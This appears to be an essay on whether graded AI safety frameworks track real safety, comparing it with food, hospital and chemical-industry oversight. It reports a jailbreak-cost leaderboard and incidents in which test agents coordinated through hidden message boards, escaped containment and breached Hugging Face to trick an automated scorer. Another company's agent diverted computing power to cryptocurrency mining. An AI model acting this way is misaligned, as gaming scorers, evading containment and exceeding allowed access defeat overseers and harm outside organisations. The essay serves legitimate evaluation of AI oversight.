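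The graders think the ineffective framework would probably leave too much risk even if the company followed it perfectly. Averaging the grades still puts it slightly ahead, while multiplying them puts it far behind.

Alaga and colleagues expect readers to combine the grades in their heads, giving each the same weight, but the formula they sketch in a footnote multiplies the three categories.

Multiplying effectiveness by adherence makes sense because a company needs both to keep risk acceptable, and good adherence can't make up for a framework that doesn't work. If a framework has a 10% chance of working when followed, and the company has an independent 90% chance of following it, the chance of both is only 9%.

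Assurance is different because a framework can keep people safe even if outsiders can't confirm that it does. A framework with 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.9 for adherence and 0.1 for assurance would get 0.08, the same as the ineffective one in the table. The product is therefore closer to a measure of how confident outsiders can be than of how safe the company is. That may be what a regulator wants, but a low product doesn't show which problem the company has.

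The weights in the formula that Alaga and colleagues suggest also can't change how frameworks rank. They are meant to make some categories count for more than others, but the formula multiplies the weighted categories together, so doubling the weight on effectiveness, for example, doubles every framework's total. Graders could make effectiveness count for more by squaring its score. The totals in the table would then be about 0.008 and 0.13, and the middling framework's lead would grow from less than threefold to sixteenfold.

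Some ties in SaferAI's weighted averages conceal important differences between frameworks. For instance, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall. xAI scored higher on identifying risks (22% to 14%) and analysing them (21% to 11%), but lower on risk treatment, the measures that reduce risk (5% to 14%). xAI's 5% was the lowest risk treatment score of the twelve companies.

Multiplying the grades helps only if the effectiveness grade is accurate. Suppose the ineffective framework in the table is so well written that graders give it 0.9 for effectiveness instead of 0.1. Its product rises to 0.73, more than three times that of the middling framework. No formula can correct a wrong grade like this, and graders are especially likely to give one if they have only the company's own text to judge from.

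### Writing to the rubric

Once graders publish a rubric, companies know what earns points, which is partly the purpose. Alaga and colleagues hope that companies will compete for better grades and start a "race to the top". SaferAI scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published a specific suggestion for improvement with each one.

A company can act on such a suggestion by changing what it does or only what it writes. Rewriting is usually easier, and if enough companies do only that, grades will rise without any fall in risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Both groups of graders recognize this danger. Alaga and colleagues mention "safety washing", in which companies claim that their frameworks are better than they are. SaferAI notes that public assessment might encourage companies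 to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

There is good evidence that at least one company, xAI, writes its framework with an outside checklist in mind. In August 2025, xAI said it was particularly concerned with events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the definition in California's new law, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and said that its framework complied with that law. The June 2026 version takes its four main areas of risk from the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Footnotes credit the code for the analysis and some of the terminology.

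Companies can start from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample language and placeholder sections for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European code. METR warns that it doesn't believe the document is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Templates like this help companies see what a complete framework looks like, but a company could fill in the blanks and cover most of the expected topics without doing any of the work needed to show that its safeguards are good enough.

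These examples concern legal requirements, which companies must meet regardless of what graders think. There is much weaker evidence that companies write their frameworks to score well on the voluntary rubrics. The most suggestive case is G42, which SaferAI ranked highly after helping to write its framework, but SaferAI's advice may simply have made the framework better.

The low scores SaferAI gave also suggest that, as of 2025, few companies were trying hard to raise them. Designating an executive risk officer in a framework would be one of the easier ways to gain points, yet the median score for this was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies also got 0% for internal audit. xAI would presumably have kept its numbers if it had been trying to please graders who reward clear thresholds. Companies may try harder to raise their scores now that SaferAI has published its full criteria and suggestions.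 The clearest sign of this would be a framework whose grade rose while tests showed no improvement in the company's safeguards.

### Why vagueness may be worse

Defenders of procedural grading can reply that critics rely on the clarity the rubrics reward. Stein-Perlman could attack the 1-in-20 limit because xAI had written it down. If xAI had promised only "robust protections against misuse", he would have had no number to criticise, and the protections might have been just as weak. The June 2026 framework is harder to criticise in this way, but that is not a reason to trust it more.

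The graders make a similar case. Alaga and colleagues want companies to lose marks for imprecise commitments, because two people can read the same sentence and understand the company's promise differently. SaferAI argues that a company's safeguards imply a risk tolerance even if the company never states one, but that outsiders will struggle to scrutinise an unstated tolerance or notice if it changes.

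If critics are harder on specific mistakes than on silence, they may encourage companies to say less. In a 2024 post, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's framework "promising" and OpenAI's "unpromising". A commenter agreed that OpenAI's thresholds were too high, but pointed out that OpenAI had at least given its best guess about the most dangerous models, whereas Anthropic had put off making commitments about them. The commenter thought praising Anthropic might reward it for avoiding the hardest part of the problem. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic openly acknowledged the gap and could still fill it well, while OpenAI had already chosen thresholds he considered unreasonable.

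An acknowledged gap is better than a bad rule if the company fills it before the dangerous models arrive, but outsiders can't be sure that it will. In the same discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher defended his company's cautious wording, saying that the science was at an early stage and the company wanted to try out the framework before committing to it. That was reasonable for a first version in 2024. The company says its 2025 revision describes how it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable.

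The defenders' reply gives graders a good reason to reward clear commitments, which make errors easier to find, but not to treat those commitments as sufficient. A grader could give xAI credit for publishing its 1-in-20 limit and still conclude that the limit was too lax.

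## Do companies with better-graded frameworks turn out to be safer?

A framework grade could be a useful sign of safety even if the graders never test a safeguard, because companies that write their frameworks carefully might also build their safeguards carefully. This is hard to check because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the size that frameworks address. The available evidence covers indirect measures of safety: how graders rate a company's other work, how hard its models are to misuse, and whether its models have escaped its control.

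### Whether graders agree

If two graders disagree about which of two companies is doing better, they can't both be measuring safety accurately. In the clearest case, SaferAI scored Meta's framework just above Google DeepMind's (21% to 20%), but AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind far above Meta (20% to 5%).

The scores for each dimension in SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* help to explain the difference. Meta did better than Google DeepMind on risk analysis (27% to 21%) and slightly better on risk identification and governance. It had published threat scenarios, such as a model carrying out a complete attack on a well-protected corporate network, and it scored higher on risk modelling than any other company. Google DeepMind did better on risk treatment, which covers safeguards (27% to 20%). The dimensions count equally, so Meta came out slightly ahead by describing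 the dangers more fully, although Google DeepMind gave a fuller account of how it would address them.

A one-point lead also means very little, since Google DeepMind would have closed the gap by scoring 50% instead of 25% on one criterion worth 4% of the total. In effect, SaferAI rated the two frameworks about equally, while AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind's overall effort four times as highly as Meta's. Both could be right if Meta's practice lagged well behind its framework, but then SaferAI's scores would be a poor guide to which company was safer.

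Graders agree more about the other companies. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's panel both ranked Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. Of the five companies with frameworks that both graded, xAI came last each time. However, the panel's view wasn't independent, since it worked partly from SaferAI's categories and evidence. Even independent graders could agree because they all recognise a well-written document.

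### Other grades from the same panel

Readers can compare companies' framework grades with the Future of Life Institute's grades in other domains. In the institute's Summer 2026 index, the Existential Safety domain covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, and safety research. The Current Harms domain includes benchmark results, publicly reported incidents, privacy and military use.

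| Company | Published framework? | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

The three companies with the best frameworks also lead on Existential Safety, but with very low grades. Reviewers found that even these three had no explicit safety strategy, and rated them above the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers. In the panel's opinion, then, the company with the best framework has no credible plan for controlling the systems it is trying to build. This is expert judgement, not a measurement of risk, but the same panel gave Anthropic's framework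 its B-.

The Current Harms grades better support the case for procedural grading, at least initially. Among the five companies with frameworks, none scores higher on Current Harms than a company with a better-graded framework. Across all nine companies, converting the letters to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.70 between the two sets of grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

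Nine companies are too few to conclude much from, though. Even if they were a random sample of AI companies, which they aren't, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The result also depends almost entirely on the three leaders. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.12, since Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, did better on Current Harms than Meta and xAI, which have one.

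This doesn't show that frameworks make no difference to catastrophic risk, because the panel marked Meta and xAI down largely for harms that their frameworks don't address. Reviewers criticised Meta over children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding, and xAI over reports that its model Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. These harms are serious, but a company could prevent all of them and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

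Z.ai and Alibaba owe much of their advantage to benchmarks that mostly test ordinary misuse. On Stanford's HELM Safety, which covers topics like fraud, harassment and discrimination, Alibaba's model had the highest score of the eight that the institute lists. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 tests based on regulations and company policies. Neither result shows how much the model would help a determined attacker. Z.ai has also released the weights of its flagship model with no protection against tampering, so users can retrain it to stop refusing.

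The institute also lists a virology test that bears more directly on catastrophe. It consists of hazardous, expert-level questions that a model should refuse. The institute describes the score as a refusal rate but averages it with scores for which lower is better, so it is presumably the percentage of questions that the model answered. On that reading, Z.ai's model answered 98% and Alibaba's more than 99%. But good frameworks didn't guarantee good results either:

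- Google DeepMind's model answered more than 99%, the same as Alibaba's.
- OpenAI's answered 84%.
- xAI's answered 44%, almost as low as Anthropic's 42%.

The grades may also influence one another, because they come from the same panel. A reviewer who admires Anthropic's framework may grade Anthropic more generously in other domains, and a company that publishes a lot gives reviewers more to praise in every domain. Some of the 0.70 could therefore reflect the companies' reputations or openness.

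Comparing editions might reduce this problem, because a company's reputation probably changes slowly. Between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's framework grade rose from D+ to C- while its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. OpenAI's framework grade stayed the same while its Current Harms grade rose. Only Anthropic and Alibaba improved on both. But in 2026 the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, covering safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes in that grade.

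Reviewers' average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B- over the same period, even though the company had weakened what may have been its most important commitment, a promise to pause unilaterally. It now says it would consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, while others praised the framework's detail, its named responsible officer and its provision for outside reviews.

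The panel compared procedure with conduct most clearly on whistleblowing. A good whistleblowing policy includes several ways for staff to report concerns and protection from retaliation. Reviewers credited some companies with real progress on their policies, but found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with those policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

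Some of the evidence against these companies consists of allegations, which are hard to interpret because staff may complain more at a company that makes complaining easier. The institute recorded no whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but that could mean that nobody felt safe complaining.

### What it costs to defeat the safeguards

A more direct approach is to attack the safeguards, as FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, did for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological or cyber attacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

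The estimated cost of a jailbreak varied by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would probably cost more than $14,000. It broke Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. An attack on Grok that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24.

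| Company | SaferAI's score | Index grade for framework | Model FAR.AI tested | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | D | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

This is the best evidence so far that framework grades reflect real differences in companies' safeguards. The companies rank in the same order by grade as they do in FAR.AI's results, and FAR.AI measured the safeguards themselves instead of asking experts for an opinion. It published its results on 29 July 2026, after both sets of graders had finished collecting their evidence, so the results couldn't have influenced the grades.

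But with only four companies, the match could easily be a coincidence. If grades had nothing to do with safeguards, the two companies with the best grades would still have the two most robust models one time in six. All four companies also have a framework, so the comparison can't show whether having one helps.

The gaps between the grades don't match the gaps in what it cost to break the models either. The panel gave OpenAI's framework a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, the smallest possible difference, but OpenAI's model cost at least 46 times as much to break. Google DeepMind's grade was a full letter above xAI's, but both companies' models broke for less than the price of a cheap phone. The grades ranked the three companies correctly but didn't show that the big drop came between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

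Some of that drop may be due to timing. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that FAR.AI tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro was older, and a newer Google model might have done better.

Even if the pattern holds up, it could have several explanations. A framework might lead a company to build better safeguards, such as by requiring strong filters once a model reaches a threshold. Or a company with more money or more concern about safety might produce both a better framework and better filters. FAR.AI attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. In either case, the grade would be evidence about the safeguards at today's companies. But if good frameworks and good safeguards merely share a cause, a company that copied its competitors' wording would get the grade without the protection.

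FAR.AI warns that its results set a floor and don't certify any model as secure. It tested only a representative set of attacks, and its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how much damage it would do. A $14,000 barrier might be ample for a weak model but far too low for one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, since many groups capable of planning a biological attack could afford that amount.

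The leaderboard also leaves out some kinds of catastrophic risk. It tests whether people can misuse a model, but not whether thieves can steal its weights or whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest safeguards against misuse, but both had serious trouble with their own models that month.

### When agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code, in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at cyberattacks, so it had given them difficult hacking exercises in an environment it thought was isolated.

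According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message for other agents in an internal file-sharing service. Two weeks later, an agent found a way to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but their significance wasn't apparent to the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July. They closed off one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

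OpenAI didn't realise any of this until a security alert on 19 July led it to investigate. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which investigated at OpenAI's request. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their exercises without solving them properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts,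 including the agents' written reasoning, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review didn't cover the warning signs in May or the week in which OpenAI failed to notice the attack.

Anthropic had comparable failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). So the two companies with the best-graded frameworks both let models break into outside systems during testing.

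A company with no framework had a milder version of the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Alibaba agent began probing internal networks during routine training, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall, rather than its research team, caught the activity. The researchers described the episode in a paper, and the institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

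### Whether a rubric could have flagged the failure

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The attack is therefore a useful test of whether a careful reader of the rubrics could have predicted such a failure.

SaferAI's most relevant criteria were misleading about which company would have this kind of failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI the highest score of the twelve companies for covering known risks, partly because OpenAI tracked the possibility that a model would undermine its safeguards. OpenAI also scored highest, with only 50%, on showing that its protections against loss of control were sufficient. That score shouldn't have reassured anyone, but a reader relying on these criteria would have thought OpenAI was one of the companies least likely to have such a failure.

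The criterion on discovering unknown risks was more helpful. None of the twelve companies had a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk, and all scored between 0% and 10%. Such a process might reveal surprises like hundreds of agents cooperating through a file-sharing service. However, the low scores were a reason to worry about the whole industry, not OpenAI in particular.

A criterion about incident response would not have revealed the problem. Before the attack, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, including rules for escalation, named response leads and staff on call. A grader would reasonably give credit for these. Yet the people who needed to know in July didn't learn the significance of what one team had seen in May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes plans to centralise and strengthen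 the company's incident response.

The institute's panel came closest. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using its models internally before broad internal use. The attack arose from training and testing, not from ordinary use by staff, but the panel was right to worry about what models could do before release. Its Existential Safety domain also includes an indicator on monitoring and controlling models inside the company. OpenAI got a D+ in that domain, but no company did better, so the panel's low grade would have looked right whichever company had failed.

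A grader could also have found a weakness in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's framework requires full safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, and only suitable security at the High threshold. In July, OpenAI hadn't yet rated any model Critical. The model that led the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards. The framework may well have permitted those reduced safeguards, even though the agents' success suggests that OpenAI's security wasn't suitable.

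OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had a safeguard that could have helped, but its framework may not have required the company to use it where the danger arose. A grader checking only whether a framework "specifies safeguards for each threshold" wouldn't find this gap. To find it, the grader would have to ask what a model could do before the safeguards became compulsory.

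### Why incidents are a poor scoreboard

The two highest-ranked companies had the most prominent incidents. There are good reasons to expect this pattern even if their frameworks made them safer than their competitors, so it doesn't show that good grades are worthless or a bad sign.

The most obvious is that they have very capable models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and combined several previously unknown security flaws. A company whose models can't do that won't have this kind of incident, however poor its framework is. Its safety record may get worse as its models improve.

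These companies also do a lot of testing, and graders reward them for it, as SaferAI did when it gave OpenAI 90% for drawing out its models' abilities. The exercises that led to the attack were a test of this kind, and OpenAI deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents that drove the attack also used unusually large amounts of computation to reason about their tasks. A company that never ran such demanding tests would have avoided this incident, but would know less about how dangerous its models were.

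This doesn't fully excuse OpenAI, because a company that runs more dangerous tests needs better containment. Graders who reward thorough testing without asking about containment could encourage companies to take more risk.

Companies also differ in how many incidents they detect and disclose, which makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a hypothetical careless company's agents break out ten times a year, and it detects and reports 20% of the cases. A careful company's agents break out four times, and it reports 75%. The public would hear about two incidents at the careless company and three at the careful one. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face made the intrusion public before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so the public might have learned of it even if OpenAI had been less open. But if a poorly monitored company's agents attacked a victim that never noticed, neither the company nor the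 victim would have anything to report.

Comparing companies fairly would require knowing how many agents each one ran, how capable those agents were, how long they ran, and what share of escapes the company would have caught. Without those figures, the incidents can show that a company with a good grade may still fail to contain its models, but not whether companies with worse grades fail less often.

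The grades may also apply to rules that were no longer in force. SaferAI graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company had replaced before the first of the breaches it disclosed in July. This problem doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose April 2025 framework was still in force during the attack.

The Future of Life Institute's panel saw more recent frameworks, but it considered no evidence from after 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's disclosures. If the next edition marks both companies down, the grades will match the incidents better, but only because the reviewers will have read about them.

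## What have other industries learned from grading procedures?

AI has had too few incidents, and companies report them too unevenly, to show whether good procedure goes with safety. Other industries have longer records. SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, but major accidents are so rare in nuclear power and aviation that it is hard to learn much by counting them. Hospitals, chemical plants and food processors are more useful because inspectors have checked their procedures for years and researchers can count deaths, emissions and infections.

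### Requiring a plan instead of a result

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain why a regulator would ask for good procedure. A regulator can tell a firm what to do, such as which filter to fit to a chimney. It can set a result, such as a limit on the chimney's emissions, and leave the method to the firm. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and check that the plan works, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

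Since the late 1990s, American food safety rules have required meat and fish processors to follow a procedure called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Each firm lists what could contaminate the food at each stage of production. It then identifies the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check each limit, what to do after a breach and how to prevent another. The regulator gives examples of hazards and responses, but the firm chooses its own limits. An AI safety framework has much the same design, with capability thresholds in place of cooking temperatures.

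Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to be most useful when the regulator can't easily measure the harm, and so can't enforce a result, and when firms differ too much, or their technology changes too quickly, for one method to suit them all. Firms in this position know far more than the regulator about where the dangers are, and a planning requirement makes them use that knowledge. Food contamination meets both conditions. Laboratory results can arrive after perishable food has left the plant, and even makers of the same fruit juice use different ingredients, processes and buildings.

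But a firm may not want to use what it knows. Coglianese and Lazer compare the cost of planning with what the firm expects to gain from it, and then ask whether the finished plan is worth carrying out for the firm's own sake. This gives four cases:

| Would the firm plan unprompted? | Would it carry out the plan unprompted? | What the regulator has to enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | The EU's voluntary scheme for environmental management |
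| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A firm that hoped to save money by cutting waste, then found it would cost more |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

In the third case, a firm can be better off not planning, as Coglianese and Lazer show with an example. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and expects to gain nothing otherwise. It will plan if planning costs less than $100,000. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000, even before the cost of planning, so it has a reason not to plan. An AI company has a similar reason not to test its models too hard if its framework requires expensive safeguards whenever a test reveals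 a dangerous ability.

Coglianese and Lazer think the fourth case is probably the most common. It is also the hardest for the regulator, which has to judge both whether the plan is any good and whether the firm follows it.

### Whether the plans made food safer

The early results of HACCP were encouraging. The US Department of Agriculture found that Salmonella was about 10% to 60% less common in meat and poultry than before HACCP, depending on the product. The combined rate of illness from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer report these figures but caution that they don't control for other changes.

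The department also set limits for E. coli and Salmonella and sampled meat to see whether plants met them. The fall in Salmonella may therefore be due as much to this testing against limits as to the plans.

Many of the plans were also poor. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, in 42 cases because of an incomplete hazard analysis. Everything else in a HACCP plan depends on that analysis, so a plant that overlooked a source of contamination could follow its plan perfectly and still ship contaminated meat.

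The department had inspectors in every plant with access to the records, but they could judge only whether a plant was carrying out its plan (adherence), not whether the plan was well designed (adequacy). Few had enough expertise in microbial contamination. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

The Massachusetts law shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. It requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state credits the law with part of a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in emissions. Massachusetts did better than the national average, but so did many other New England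 states that had no such law.

### Hospitals and deaths

Accreditation is the closest thing hospitals have to a framework grade. An outside body inspects a hospital against standards for how it should run and gives it a certificate if it does well enough. The Joint Commission is the largest such body in the United States. State agencies instead review the hospitals that don't seek accreditation.

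Researchers at Harvard compared the two groups in the *BMJ* in 2018. Their sample had 4,400 hospitals, according to Commins, in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*. Of these, 3,337 had accreditation, 2,847 of them from the Joint Commission, and 1,063 had a state review. The researchers looked at about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who went into hospital with one of 15 common medical conditions or for one of six common types of surgery. Healthcare Dive gives the death rates, and Carolyn Crist, in Physician's Weekly, gives the share of patients who had to return to hospital:

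| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in readmissions was statistically significant, but the difference in deaths didn't meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Patients gave slightly better ratings to the state-reviewed hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors, although many people regard its certificate as the gold standard.

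These results are weaker evidence against grading than they may seem. Every hospital in the study had some kind of inspection, so the researchers compared two kinds of inspection, not inspection with none. And a difference of 0.4 percentage points would matter if it were real and accreditation had caused it, because it would mean four fewer deaths for every 1,000 medical patients.

Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation by counting published research. Of 170 articles with a statistical analysis, 79% favoured accreditation or certification, 13% were neutral, 5% had mixed results and 2% were negative. The count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and journals may be more likely to publish positive findings than null ones. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable for hospitals, but for AI safety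 frameworks it would mean measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can do well.

A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers a narrower set of 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found none, and none found overall harm. Some compare hospitals by how fully they met the standards, which comes close to testing whether a better grade means a safer hospital. Patients in the hospitals that met more of the standards were less likely to die. However, all the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality came from either the Joint Commission's programme or a Danish one, and several other studies found no link. Hospitals with more money and better staff might also meet more standards and lose fewer patients, even if the standards had no effect.

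Studying the same hospitals before and after accreditation avoids part of this problem. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* did this in South Korea. After the hospitals gained accreditation, significantly fewer heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days, while staffing and the kinds of patients did not change significantly. But deaths might have fallen anyway as treatments improved. Hospitals that met the criteria on patient care, which include diagnosis, treatment and surgery, also had lower mortality than those that didn't. This is more persuasive because the criteria describe things that staff do to patients, which could plausibly save lives.

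The choice of accreditor seems to matter less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with hospitals accredited by DNV on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour (p = 0.0167). If there were no real differences, 24 independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about a third of the time.

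The hospital research as a whole makes a modest benefit plausible. It comes from a field where doctors can test most treatments directly, so the people who write the standards already have a good idea which practices keep patients alive.

### Chemical companies that promised to do better

Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry, resembles AI safety frameworks more closely. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, when public trust was low after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

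The codes were procedural. For example, they required companies to keep reducing waste and releases, but not by any particular amount. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently fell short, but had never done so.

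In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by their toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

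Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then controlled for lasting differences between companies, which meant relying on the few that joined or left during the period. The gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse, though more confident that it hadn't made them better.

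The industry's total emissions alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. They fell by almost half over the decade, and the industry improved faster after the programme started. But the extra progress came from non-members, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked mainly by drawing outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

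King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Their models explained very little of the variation between companies. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The codes also covered more than emissions, so the programme might have prevented accidents or improved emergency planning without this showing up in an analysis of routine pollution.

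King and Lenox think the programme attracted poor performers partly because membership gave them cover. If every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to tell the good ones from the bad. Procedures can also attract stronger companies. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management procedures. The adopters went out of business far less often than similar companies that hadn't adopted it. The standard may have helped them, or healthier companies may have been more likely to adopt it, since researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. Business survival isn't safety, but a framework that earns a good grade for its procedures could likewise come from a careful company or from one that needs protection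 from criticism, and the grade can't distinguish between them.

Nuclear power is a more hopeful comparison. King and Lenox cite a study by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute assessed companies itself and had a government regulator behind it. It twice passed an assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition. If these conditions explain the success, a company that copies the nuclear industry's procedures into a framework gets only part of what made them work.

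Responsible Care later moved in the same direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of compliance. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

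### Why checks drift towards paperwork

Outside inspections can end up checking only a firm's own paperwork. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced HACCP for seafood, it could inspect each processor only once a year, and it usually looked at a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running when the inspector came, so the inspector just read paperwork the firm had written. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms are asked to plan mainly because they know about hazards an inspector would never spot, but a firm gains little by listing such a hazard if it is expensive to fix.

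Power's *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book about the spread of auditing in Britain and North America, describes this problem more generally. Politicians and the public want organisations to be accountable, but auditors often can't observe whether a school teaches well or a hospital treats people well. They instead audit the organisation's system for controlling itself, checking whether it has a policy, whether somebody signed the form and whether the records are complete. The organisation responds by producing more of what auditors can check, and everyone gradually comes to treat good records as good work. Even an honest and thorough audit can therefore reassure people about the records without showing that the work is good.

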